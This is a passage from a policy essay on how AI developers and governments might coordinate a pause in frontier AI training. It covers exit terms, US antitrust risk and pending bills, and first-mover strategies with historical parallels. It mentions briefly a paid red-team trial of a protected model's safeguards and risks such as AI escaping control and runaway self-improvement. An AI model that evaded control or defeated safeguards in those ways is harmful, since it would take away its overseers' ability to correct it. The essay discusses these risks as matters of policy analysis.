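| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No condition at all | Medium | High | Low | Medium |

A fixed date is the simplest way to end the pause, because everyone can tell when it has arrived. In Gan's model, a scheduled restart also removes the reason to cheat in the last few months. But AI may be no safer on that date than before the pause, and developers who expect the pause to lapse will spend its final months preparing to race.

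Safety milestones address the reason for the pause, but companies will work hard to pass whatever test the parties choose. Finke describes a trial by Zou and colleagues in which paid testers tried to make a protected AI system produce harmful output. None succeeded on all ten test cases in a combined 3,000 hours. When the researchers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A milestone based on the first trial would have relaxed the limit too early. Waiting for a period without AI accidents could keep the limit in place too long, because somebody who wanted the pause to continue could cause an accident.

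A vote on whether to continue the pause lets the parties use evidence that nobody foresaw when they signed. The result may depend mostly on what happens if they disagree. If ending the pause requires a unanimous vote, any party can hold the others to it. The United States and China would probably each insist instead that continuing the pause require a unanimous vote, so that either could resume development without the other's permission.

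Finke's recommendation combines all three. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit. These conditions would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. If the parties had not agreed on the conditions by the end of the five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. The plan sensibly allows for how little anyone knows today, but five years is much longer than cooperation lasts in any of Gan's examples. The parties would need to freeze chip stocks, make monitoring much cheaper or review the terms long before the fifth year.

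### How an unclear exit keeps parties out

A state that does not know when a pause will end cannot work out how much it will lose by joining. Suppose a pause is worth 20 to a government, which loses 1 for each month the pause lasts. If the pause is certain to end after a year, joining is worth 8. But if there is a 30 percent chance that another party will block the ending and make the pause last five years, the expected loss rises to 26.4. The government is then better off staying out, even though the pause will most likely end on time.

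If the agreement does not mention withdrawal, Article 56 of the Vienna Convention generally does not allow states to leave, unless the parties intended to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to. Finke expects states to prefer an agreement with a plausible way out, since their view of AI's risks and benefits may change quickly. A state with no lawful way to leave might also cheat instead, which would give the others less warning than a formal withdrawal would.

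An exit that is too easy also puts off the same governments, because each is joining on the understanding that the others will stay. Finke would let a state withdraw only after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. The typical case would be a country outside the agreement suddenly acquiring enough chips to compete. Four months is about how long the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far, but about 72 percent of 86 international agreements in a study that Finke cites required longer notice.

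Two years into a pause, Gan's main follower would need 5.7 months to catch up with the leader. If it began training on the day it gave notice, it would still be behind when the four-month notice period ended and the others could restart. But the follower with 18 percent of the leader's compute would need only 2.6 months, so it could catch up before then. Inspectors must therefore stay until the notice expires, and if a departing state expels them, the others should be free to restart at once.

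The restart also needs limits. At Gan's rate of growth, developers would have 64 times as much compute after a three-year pause as when it began, and they could use all of it immediately if the pause ended abruptly. Finke prefers to raise the limit in steps. A clause for MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP might read: "The cap triples every six months, unless the evaluators have reported a breach since the last increase or any two parties object." Training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP would become legal at the fifth increase, and the parties could stop at any of the four earlier increases if something went wrong.

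## Giving the agreement legal force

The sample clauses so far all assume that the parties can lawfully sign them, which is doubtful in the United States, home to most of the leading developers. If three labs promise each other not to start a larger training run between June and November, they are competitors agreeing to hold back a product, and American courts are very suspicious of such agreements.

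### Why a joint pause looks like a cartel

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. A few kinds of agreement, including those to fix prices or limit output, are illegal per se, so courts condemn them without considering the reasons for them. Felstead argues that a joint pause could count as a limit on output, because the labs would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

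The Supreme Court wrote in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984) that output limits are ordinarily illegal per se because "the probability that these practices are anticompetitive is so high". The NCAA, which runs American college sport, had limited how many football games its members could sell to television. The Court did not apply the per se rule, because teams can't play in a league without agreeing on some restraints. It considered the NCAA's reasons for the limit but still struck it down. This outcome is slightly more encouraging for a pause than the usual rule, because labs might argue that nobody can build safe frontier AI without similar restraints. However, they would have to explain how they all sell AI today without any.

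Even if the court let the labs give their reasons, it might not accept safety as one of them. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous engineering. The Court called this defence "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It said that Congress had decided that competition produces better results, and that judges could not make an exception for an industry in which competition seemed dangerous.

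The usual argument for a pause is that competition between AI labs is dangerous, which conflicts with this ruling. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic if monitors supervised the pause and a failed test had triggered it, since the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who have no dealings with the labs. That seems possible, but the engineers also claimed to be protecting the public. Labs would have a stronger case with evidence that a particular model is dangerous than with a general complaint about racing.

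Felstead mainly argues that the terms that make a pause effective also help to prove an unlawful agreement. Plaintiffs often have to infer a cartel from how companies behave, but a register of signed promises would give them the names and dates. A developer's notice that its model had failed a test would be evidence that rivals coordinated their output, monthly inspections that they checked on each other, and penalties that they enforced the deal. Without these terms the labs would be safer in court, but they would again have only statements of conditional willingness that nobody can rely on.

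If the labs lost an antitrust case, private plaintiffs could collect three times their loss. Suppose 50 million subscribers prove that a six-month pause cost them $10 a month each. They lost $3 billion, so the award would be $9 billion. Split among the five labs in the earlier example, that is $1.8 billion each, or 60 percent of what each lab gained from the pause. The plaintiffs could also collect the full $9 billion from one lab. State attorneys general could sue whatever federal officials decided, and Felstead expects the prospect of years in court to deter labs even from a pause that courts would uphold.

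Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini have already sued over an alleged agreement to slow down. They filed a proposed national class action against OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). They say the companies made the agreement on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and the others endorsed it, and that slower progress would make their subscriptions less valuable. The claim looks weak on the public record, since Musk promised nothing and no company accepted a limit on its speed. A signed pause would be an explicit agreement, which these plaintiffs currently have to infer. They accept that each company may slow down by itself, and that companies may ask the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

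### Four legal forms

Developers can choose among several legal forms for a slowdown. Of the private forms, the more binding ones generally carry more legal risk.

| Legal form | What holds a lab to the pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel voluntary pauses | Its own judgement and public pressure | Low, if each lab really decides alone |
| Separate contracts with a shared auditor | Its contract with the auditor | Intermediate |
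| Formal agreement among the labs | A contract with its rivals, if a court will enforce it | High, and possibly illegal per se |
| Statute | A regulator and the courts | Little or none for doing what the law requires |

Parallel pauses are the safest private option because a Section 1 case requires an agreement. But a lab that says "I will if you will" is not clearly acting alone. On Velleman's account, a rival who answers "Then I will" completes a joint commitment, which is very close to what a plaintiff would need to prove. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, has even acted against an offer that nobody accepted. In 2006 it settled a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, whose chief executive had used a call with investors to set out the company's terms for ending a price war with its main rival. Conditional offers to pause concern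 safety rather than prices, but they are uncomfortably similar in form to the Valassis offer.

Felstead considers separate contracts between each lab and a shared auditor easier to defend than a direct agreement between the labs. But one lab's failed test still stops another lab's work, so a court may see the separate contracts as a joint restraint. This is more likely if each contract takes effect only when rival labs sign the same one, because the labs have then in substance agreed with each other. Dropping that condition would reduce the legal risk, but a lab could then end up pausing alone.

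A formal agreement among the labs is less binding than it seems. Courts generally won't order a company to carry out an illegal restraint of trade, so a lab sued by its partners for cheating could argue that the contract was illegal from the start. The labs would then have taken on most of the legal risk without gaining a reliable promise.

A statute would avoid both problems. If Congress required developers to stop at specified capability thresholds, companies that stopped would be obeying the law, not conspiring. Felstead calls this the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.

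American farm law shows how a statute could build on a private agreement. Under a 1937 act, growers can vote on rules for selling a crop, which sometimes limit the quantity sold. If two-thirds approve, the Secretary of Agriculture can make the rules binding on every business that handles the crop in that region. Congress could similarly let a regulator extend a pause to every frontier developer once enough of them had signed. This would prevent a fifth lab from continuing to race while the other four pause. The arrangement would need close supervision, because farmers have used such rules to keep prices up.

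### Guidance, clearance and exemption

In September Amodei asked the government for a middle course, "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for one. Either could be right, depending on what the labs want to do, because describing their safety methods to each other carries far less legal risk than agreeing to limit training.

Fear of antitrust law may already be preventing modest cooperation. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* quotes testimony from Chris Meserole, the head of the Frontier Model Forum, that its members had not even discussed how to counter distillation of their models by foreign rivals. According to the article, the government also asks developers for a voluntary 30-day review before they release a new frontier model. Several companies might be willing to allow more time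 if their competitors did too, but coordinating this could be unlawful. The article's authors helped to develop the legislation they recommend, so they have a stake in showing that the problem is serious. They also acknowledge that competition and personal rivalry discourage cooperation.

Companies can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, or the FTC for an advisory opinion, before they carry out a plan. Just Security objects that the answer often takes months, which would be too slow after a model has failed a test. But labs could submit the whole scheme in advance, including its triggers and end date, and then they would not need new permission for each pause.

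A favourable letter would describe only how the agency intends to use its own powers, so subscribers and states could still sue. Informal White House approval of the plan wouldn't prevent those suits either. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that officials' tacit approval would not have protected oil companies that fixed prices. A reliable waiver therefore has to come from Congress.

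Congress has done this before for cybersecurity. In April 2014 the two antitrust agencies announced that antitrust law should not obstruct legitimate sharing of information about cyber threats. Companies remained nervous, and in December 2015 Congress wrote the protection into law. By early December 2026 the agencies had published no guidance on pausing AI. They withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration among competitors in late 2024 and have since asked for comments on a replacement. The International Center for Law & Economics was among those urging them to restore safe harbours, which are categories of agreement that the agencies presume to be lawful.

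#### The July bill

The most relevant proposal in Congress is the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, which Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced in July 2026. It would allow companies to agree to delay or limit the training, development or release of AI if their only purpose was to reduce certain serious risks. These include help with biological weapons, loss of human control, and self-improvement that makes such dangers substantially more likely. Before the delay began, the companies would have to tell the Justice Department which risk they were addressing and how far the restriction went.

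This would make a mutual slowdown lawful without requiring one. It would also make a formal agreement more useful, since labs could ask a court to enforce a lawful contract. But the protection has three weaknesses:

- Companies would have to prove their good faith and exclusive purpose after somebody sued them. A lab that also welcomed the pause because it was short of chips might fail.
- The attorney general could ask a court to stop a pause that was reasonably likely to increase the listed risks overall. One of those risks is the development of threatening AI by China, so an administration that opposed a pause could argue that it helped China to catch up.
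- Some penalties might remain illegal. Senator Schiff's office's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026) lists boycotts among the things the bill would not allow. Labs that jointly refused to supply a holdout could be taking part in one.

The bill has support in both parties, and nine Republican and Democratic representatives introduced a House bill of the same name (U.S. House, 2026), which went to the Judiciary Committee. One of them, Bob Latta, had already proposed nearly the same exemption in June, in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (U.S. House). *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had also secured a narrow exemption in this year's defence bill at one stage. By early December there was no public sign that Congress had enacted any of these proposals.

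#### Opposition to an exemption

Many officials distrust the companies' motives. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption covering a coordinated slowdown. "Moat-digging" means using the rules to keep out smaller competitors. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that want both more safety regulation and an exemption. Republican senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse.

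Antitrust specialists are less hostile, but most of the experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption from Congress, though they thought agency guidance would help. One thought the rule of reason could handle legitimate cooperation, and warned against a general exemption because industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another objected that agencies and courts may not be allowed to weigh public safety against a loss of competition, and cited the engineers' case.

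The last objection is the most serious for a pause. The rule of reason is flexible, but it helps the labs only if a court applies it and accepts safety as a benefit. The two Supreme Court cases put both in doubt. Guidance could reassure labs that want to share test results, but they would need a statute to agree to a binding limit on training.

American permission would not protect companies under foreign law either. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that limit production or technical development. It allows exceptions for agreements that promote progress and give consumers a fair share of the benefit, if the restrictions are indispensable and substantial competition survives. China's Anti-Monopoly Law prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrict output or the development of new technology, but has an exception for public interests such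 as environmental protection and disaster relief. A safety pause might fit that exception more easily than anything in the Sherman Act, though companies would have to show that the pause did not severely restrict competition.

### What governments have offered

Apart from the July bill, the American government and legislators have mostly considered how to supervise developers one at a time. Only some of the proposals could make all developers slow down.

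| Measure | Position in early December 2026 | Effect on a mutual slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Signed and voluntary | Neither compulsory nor newly lawful |
| Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act | Before Congress | Lawful, after notice to the Justice Department |
| FRONTIER Act, revised version | Before Congress | Neither, though the government could block a dangerous model |
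| MONITOR Act | Before Congress | Neither, though every advanced model would need approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Compulsory, if the government used its power to limit capability growth |
| Amodei's principles | Outline in an essay | Compulsory for frontier companies, if Congress enacted them |

#### The White House Accord

On 29 September, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. The accord is "morally binding", which means that no court can enforce it, but The Free Press Journal's *President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign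 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026) notes that it leaves room for federal legislation later.

The accord does not call for a slowdown. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Because the accord is not a statute, it also does not protect the signatories from an antitrust suit if they decide to slow down together.

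*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House task force on AI has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. These audits could still be useful to a later agreement. If the auditors had to account for all of a company's computing power, they could later check a cap on training, but not if they examined only the company's internal procedures.

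#### Three bills in Congress

The three main proposals for regulating frontier AI would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. The FRONTIER Act has changed considerably on that point. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the July version, which was meant to replace differing state rules with uniform national standards.

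Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least demanding of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. Blocking one dangerous model could delay its developer for months, but rivals whose models passed would carry on. Separate if-then commitments have the same weakness, and they also let a developer rewrite its own threshold.

Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. Just Security reports that the government has already held back individual models this year, including two of Anthropic's, which were under export controls for 18 days. MONITOR would put every company through the same check, and a slow regulator could slow all of them. But a company could keep training more capable models and using them internally while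 it waited, so the Act would regulate releases much more than the race to develop better models.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy, comes closest to a compulsory mutual slowdown. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable when their models' unintended actions affect third parties, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Such a limit could apply to all American developers at once, so none would have to trust the others' promises, and complying would not be a conspiracy.

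But the draft would allow the government to slow development without requiring it to. Trump has rejected calls to regulate AI, and his administration might never use that power. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not begin until mid-2028. A rule that took effect automatically when a test result or compute measurement crossed a set level would leave less to the government's discretion.

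#### Amodei's principles

Amodei proposed five principles for frontier AI legislation in November: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing. Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, summarises what they would require of companies at or near the frontier:

1. They would assess the risks whenever a frontier model began training or internal use, and disclose serious incidents.
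2. The government or licensed testers would examine models, with power to block both their release and internal training.
3. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access like an employee's.
4. A company would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
5. Capability thresholds would block the training or deployment of models whose safety and security had not improved to match.

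The second and fifth principles could stop development altogether at a company that failed to meet the standard, even though Amodei rejects a general pause. If all the leading companies reached a threshold without adequate safeguards, the law would stop them all. This would make if-then commitments compulsory, so a company could no longer drop its commitment on the grounds that its rivals had not made the same promise.

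The fourth principle would slow companies even if they met every safety standard. Amodei proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic's own experimental wait is 14 days. Häggström (2026) scorns this voluntary wait in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He supposes that six more generations of Claude models separate the start of runaway self-improvement from a critical level of capability. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, while six of the proposed legal waits would total 12 to 18 months. The actual delay would be shorter in both cases, because researchers could keep working with the previous model during each wait.

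Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and thinks that complying with it should not protect a company from being sued for harm caused by carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees on both points. Lawsuits alone would coordinate a slowdown poorly, because they usually come after the harm and target one company at a time. But if a company expected to pay for damage caused by racing, that could give it another reason to support a common limit.

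None of this would bind a developer in China. An American law could address this with its own participation condition, since Congress can make a rule take effect when the executive finds that another government has acted. A clause might read: "The limit on training applies from the date on which the Secretary of Commerce certifies that China enforces an equivalent limit. It ends 60 days after the Secretary withdraws the certificate." If China passed a matching law, each government would wait for the other to enforce its limit first, like the two labs that each promised to stop second. To avoid this deadlock, each government should certify the other's law once it is enacted. Inspectors could then confirm enforcement as a condition for keeping the limit in place.

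## Who moves first

Even if the terms of an agreement are good, someone has to move first. A developer that wants a mutual slowdown can make a standing offer to pause, which becomes binding only once rivals match it. It can pause alone for a limited time and resume if nobody follows. Or it can take small steps to slow down, whatever its rivals do, and invite them to respond with steps of their own.

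| Opening move | Cost to the mover | What rivals learn | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing offer | Very little until rivals accept, apart from some legal risk | Which terms the mover says it would accept | Everybody makes an offer and nobody signs |
| Pause that lapses | Part of its lead, and perhaps customers and investors | That the mover will give up something valuable | Rivals use the time to catch up |
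| Small steps | A little each time | Whether the mover keeps its word | The steps are too small to matter, or rivals praise them and carry on |

In early December, Amodei had a standing offer to support a pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China, according to Betz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*. Rivals learn little from this offer, because a developer with no wish to pause could safely make the same one while China stays out. Public offers also carry some legal risk. Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the antitrust suit against four AI companies relies on their own public statements, including Amodei's and Altman's remarks about a waiver.

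A pause gives rivals better evidence because the developer that moves first sacrifices something, but the sacrifice can be large. Anthropic warned in June that one developer slowing down alone could make everyone less safe if less cautious developers kept going, as The Irish Times reported in *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026).

### Alexander's case against stopping alone

In autumn 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander set off a long argument about unilateral pauses with his essay *Against SURA*. SURA stands for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". In a passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander attributes to SURA's supporters three demands on those who take the alignment problem seriously: AI companies must stop, whatever their rivals do; employees should quit, even if they work on safety; and countries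 should ban or heavily restrict AI progress, even if others race on. Alexander objects that SURA has "no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway".

Scott Alexander is open to pausing. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 427*, he complained that people kept falsely claiming a pause had to be unilateral. His first choice, which he calls Plan A, is a mutual pause that includes governments. His second is a pause that the most safety-minded companies arrange among themselves, which he groups with all other options under Plan C. As Buterin (2026) summarises Plan C in *Contra Scott on SURA*, the safety-minded companies would first widen their lead, then pause together just before AI became dangerously superintelligent. They would use the lead to make one system safe and release it at the last moment before the others caught up.

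Alexander thinks Plan A is best but will probably fail, so a large share of the good outcomes depends on Plan C. If the most careful companies stop now, they lose the lead that Plan C needs. Decker (2026) agrees in *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post sponsored by the company Mechanize, arguing that developers can take costly precautions only if they are ahead and have some market power. A pause by the leaders, he argues, would therefore let the trailing companies catch up and push everyone to take more risks.

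Mowshowitz thinks Alexander's strongest point is that Plan A will probably fail. But he expects, without being sure, that moderate forms of stopping would help even Plan C, and he thinks the two sides differ less in practice than they seem to.

Plan C's own weakness is that it delays the joint pause until the leading companies are closest to superintelligence, when cheating would gain them the most and they would have the least time to negotiate. It therefore needs an agreement among those companies as much as Plan A needs one among governments. The companies would do better to sign it early, with a trigger for the pause, than to start negotiating when the danger arrives.

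### Irving's limited pause

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, replied that Alexander had attacked a weak version of the idea. In the version he defends in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026), a frontier lab announces that it has stopped all its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capabilities experiments too. It moves the staff to alignment and product work instead of dismissing them. The lab defines the pause in terms of its own teams and projects, which is much easier than agreeing on a definition with competitors, and offers to adapt that definition as others join. If its pause doesn't lead others to pause, the lab resumes training.

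A rough calculation shows how much the right to resume matters. Suppose AI has an 80 percent chance of turning out well if a careful lab stays in front, and a 60 percent chance if a rival takes its place. RogerDearnaley uses these figures to defend Anthropic in a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). Suppose also that a joint pause would raise the chance to 95 percent, and that if the lab paused briefly, found no partners and resumed, the lead it lost would lower the chance from 80 to 77 percent.

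| What the careful lab does | Chance of a good outcome if rivals follow | If they don't | How likely rivals must be to follow for this to beat racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops for good | 95% | 60% | More than 57% |
| Pauses, then resumes | 95% | 77% | More than 17% |
| Makes a standing offer | 95% | 80% | Any chance at all |

Alexander's argument is strong against stopping for good, which makes sense only if rivals are more likely than not to follow. It is much weaker against Irving's limited pause. The standing offer looks best in the table, but rivals may be less likely to respond to it than to a pause. If the offer has a 5 percent chance of success, the limited pause is better once its own chance exceeds about 21 percent. The choice depends on how much more persuasive an actual pause is than a promise to pause, and nobody has good evidence about that for AI companies.

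The 77 percent figure depends on the lab being able to restart. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that investment drives AI's short-run progress, and that a pause would probably destroy its momentum and bring on an AI winter, a long slump in funding and progress. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, KatjaGrace (2026) sees little risk of AI development staying stopped for an extremely long time, because people won't forget about something so valuable. Both are writing about a general halt to AI development. If one lab stops for three months while others continue, investment in AI will continue too, but some of it may move to the lab's rivals.

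Irving also argues that a conditional pause isn't always easier for a company to agree to than an outright one. A conditional deal requires the company to act, or promise to act, on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing and why. Companies don't usually make decisions on that kind of evidence.

This is a good objection to vague offers such as Anthropic's in June. It is weaker against a register of signed promises, because a lab can look up who has signed, though it must still judge later whether the signatories are complying. Irving's own plan has a similar problem, because the lab has to decide whether a rival that postpones one training run during the pause counts as following. It could avoid the question by combining its pause with a standing offer: "We have stopped all frontier training today. We will resume on 1 May unless at least two developers on the attached list have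 signed the attached agreement by then."

A rival could keep training until the 30 April deadline and then sign, so the pause should be short compared with the first mover's lead.

Lifland wants the United States to start the same way. American developers would pause AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and show China they were serious, while the government tried very hard to negotiate a slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, the developers would resume research, but as slowly as they could without losing.

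### Buterin's objection and Alexander's answer

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects to the reasoning behind Plan C. He thinks it amounts to the same argument as openly nationalist calls for America to win the race, namely that powerful AI is dangerous and we are the good guys, so we should build it first.

Buterin bases his case on Alexander's own earlier argument that people should prefer methods that work better for those who are right, such as logical debate, over violence, which works equally well for everyone. Buterin adds a version of the golden rule, that we should treat others in ways that would make the world better if everybody did the same. Plan C fails this test because, if everybody followed it, every lab that thinks it is the careful one would race.

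Alexander answered that he had always preferred a bargain in which everyone gains. He accepted that the safety-minded companies might fail to reach one, but denied that the next step would then be to press the better side to surrender. In his reply, which Pace (2026) quotes in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, he compared SURA to asking good people to desert the Ukrainian army, or asking a country to give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs.

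Pace offers different comparisons. In one, drug cartels are preparing to overthrow the Mexican government, and a group of citizens raises a militia to overthrow it first, promising to restore democracy afterwards. Pace asks whether a government that stopped the cartels should reward the militia or arrest it.

The two sets of analogies differ in whether a win by the better side is dangerous. A Ukrainian victory doesn't threaten Ukraine, but a careful lab's superintelligence might still kill everyone, including the lab's staff. By Dearnaley's figures, the careful lab fails one time in five, which is a terrible risk but half as large as the risk if a rival leads. So Alexander's answer is reasonable for a lab that has tried its hardest to reach a deal and failed, but by early December no lab had published an offer complete enough for a rival to sign.

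### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958–61

The nuclear powers tried both a unilateral pause and a standing offer. On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing nuclear weapons, but reserved the right to resume if the United States and Britain did not stop too. It had just finished a large series of tests and the Americans were about to begin one, so the Soviets gave up little by stopping, and Washington dismissed the announcement as propaganda. The Americans and the British kept testing, and the Soviets resumed on 30 September.

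By then the West had made its own offer. On 21 August, experts from both sides reported in Geneva that a network of monitoring stations could detect most tests. The next day, President Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year from 31 October, when treaty talks would open, provided the Soviet Union did not test either. The United States would renew the halt year by year if the two sides were setting up an inspection system and making progress on wider arms control. Britain made a similar offer.

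All three countries tested heavily before the talks opened. A pause with a start date could cause the same rush among AI developers, especially if it caps each lab's training runs at the size of the largest one it has completed. The drafters should base that cap on the runs completed by the day they propose the pause, not the day it begins.

The Soviet Union tested twice more, on 1 and 3 November. Eisenhower said this released the United States from its offer, but he kept the halt in place anyway. If he had applied his condition strictly, the moratorium would have ended in its first week.

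The nuclear testing moratorium lasted almost 34 months with no treaty and no inspectors. At the end of 1959, Eisenhower said the United States was free to resume testing but promised to give notice first, while the Soviets said they would not test unless the West did. The moratorium also left room for dispute about what counted as a test. Los Alamos, an American weapons laboratory, secretly ran experiments with tiny nuclear yields, which Eisenhower had approved on the grounds that they were not weapons tests.

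France, which had made no promise to stop testing, exploded its first bomb in February 1960. At the end of August 1961, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, citing French tests among its reasons. It began on 1 September and carried out more than 50 tests in about two months, including the largest nuclear explosion ever. It had clearly prepared for them while the talks went on. The United States resumed underground tests within two weeks but was not ready to test in the atmosphere until April 1962.

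The moratorium is encouraging because enemies kept an informal halt for nearly three years, and because a serious offer followed five months after a first move that gave up little and was widely distrusted. But the Geneva report probably did more than the Soviet halt to produce Eisenhower's offer. Secret training runs are also harder to detect from abroad than large nuclear explosions were. A similar halt in AI would need evaluators from the start, and each member would have to be as ready to restart as any member that broke the halt.

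### Osgood's graduated steps

The American psychologist Charles Osgood wanted a way out of the Cold War that didn't require either side to trust the other first. In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), he proposed that one side take a series of small conciliatory steps on its own. He called the method graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, or GRIT.

The mover announces each step in advance, says it is meant to reduce tension, and invites the other side to reply with a step of its own choosing. It carries out the step on schedule, even if the other side has promised nothing. Each step should be easy to verify and should leave the mover able to defend itself. If the other side replies with its own step, the mover's next one can be larger. If the other side exploits a step, the mover resists firmly, but only enough to restore the balance, and then tries again.

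Osgood's method differs from a standing offer because the mover acts before anyone has accepted, and from Irving's pause because no single step gives up much of the mover's lead. A series of kept promises can show a rival that the mover follows through, which a declaration alone could not.

President Kennedy made a conditional first move on 10 June 1963, when he announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Eight weeks later the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned all nuclear tests except those underground. In *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967), the sociologist Amitai Etzioni described this period as a trial of such methods and thought it had gone well. But it also helped that the Cuban missile crisis had frightened the American and Soviet governments, that both had recently finished a large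 series of atmospheric tests, and that both could continue testing underground.

### Anthropic's steps as an opening move

Amodei also has a theory of small steps, which he calls the Race to the Top. In his November essay, he writes that when new recruits have chosen Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he tells them to let the companies they turned down know. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He thinks this works best when Anthropic is the leading company, though he admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. While Osgood relied on the other side's wish for safety, Amodei relies mostly on competition for staff and customers, which may spread a practice that recruits like but is less likely to spread one that slows a company down.

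The essay announced two steps that slow Anthropic down. One is the experimental 14-day wait before a model that advances the frontier can help improve its successors. InfoQ's *“真希望谷歌把他们碾碎”* (2026), a Chinese news report, reports that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, but thinks 14 are enough to prevent the tightest loop, in which a new model starts improving its successor as soon as its own training ends. The other step delays Anthropic's next pretraining run by at least six weeks, from November to January.

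Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. 爱范儿's *刚刚，Claude 宣布推迟新模型训练，ChatGPT 也开始劝大家别卷了* (2026), another Chinese report, notes that he announced it less than two weeks after Anthropic's record IPO. Anthropic will extend the delay if its security and alignment work is not good enough by January, and is moving more than 100 technical staff from capabilities to safety.

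Lifland modelled how much time these steps would gain. All the estimates are very uncertain, and those for waiting periods assume that developers observe the waits throughout the time when AI takes over its own development.

| Waiting period | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
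| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3½ to 5 months |

The six-week postponement slows AI less, although it sounds like the larger sacrifice. In the model, it delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly low.

Häggström, who supports SURA, had earlier compared Amodei's plans to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 km/h to 50, when only stopping would be safe. After the November essay, he raised the slower speed from 50 to 85. He objects most to Amodei's refusal to adopt the longer wait without a guarantee that OpenAI and others will do the same. Häggström thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, unconditionally.

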